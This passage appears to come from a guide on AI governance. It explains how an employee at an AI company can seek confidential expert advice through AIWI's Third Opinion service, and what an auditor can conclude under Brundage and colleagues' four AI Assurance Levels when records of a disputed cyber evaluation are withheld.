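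AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an employee can consult experts. She submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI helps her reword the question and find suitable experts, who must agree to keep it confidential. It then passes answers and follow-up questions between her and the experts. To protect her identity, she should consider whether a knowledgeable member of her team could tell who wrote the question.

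The tester in our example shouldn't ask an expert whether a model that completed 24 of 100 tasks is dangerous, because her manager would recognise the numbers. She could ask instead when it is reasonable to leave impossible tasks out of a cyber test before comparing the result with a safety threshold. Disguising the source more thoroughly also leaves the expert with less information about the case. She might learn that her manager's method is common, which could save her from making a mistaken allegation, but she wouldn't learn why he chose it.

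Answers from AIWI can also take several weeks, although it tries to speed up urgent cases. An employee worried about next week's release would be better off speaking to a lawyer than waiting. AIWI doesn't guarantee anonymity, a correct answer or even that it can find an expert. It deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, which protects the employee from a later leak but removes a record that might have helped her show she acted in good faith.

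If the answer leaves her worried, AIWI can introduce her to a support organisation where she can discuss confidential facts under legal privilege. Most of these organisations have no AI specialists of their own, according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, but they can ask AIWI to bring some in. A support organisation is a better place than Third Opinion to examine the actual result.

### What an auditor can conclude when evidence is missing

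Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor relies on what the company says. The table applies the level descriptions to the disputed cyber test. The last column is an inference from what each level requires.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude with the expected access | What it could conclude if the company withholds records of the disputed test |
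|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | It found no glaring conflict between the manager's report and the documents it saw | Nothing about whether he played down the result, because this level can't detect deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | It reproduced the result, and the report did or did not select favourable figures | Only what it found in other tests, without assuming that they are representative |
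| 3, high | The report was very likely accurate, or very likely misleading | It can't give level 3 assurance, which requires authority to examine any decision |
| 4, very high | The company did not materially deceive the auditor about the result, even if it had strong reasons to try | It can't give level 4 assurance, and should treat the refusal as a possible sign of deception |

METR did not assign a level to its Hugging Face inquiry. It relied mainly on direct evidence, as a level 2 auditor would, but it examined one incident rather than OpenAI as a whole. Its findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI's safety practices are sound in general.

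At any level, an auditor should say which records it asked for, which it received, and which conclusions depend on the missing ones. "We found no evidence that the manager misled the executives" means little if the auditor never saw the manager's drafts.

Brundage and colleagues propose a rule on unjustified refusals under which the auditor could reject the company's claim that the model was below the threshold. But the auditor should not conclude from the refusal alone that the manager lied. He may have no say in what the company releases, and the missing drafts might even clear him.
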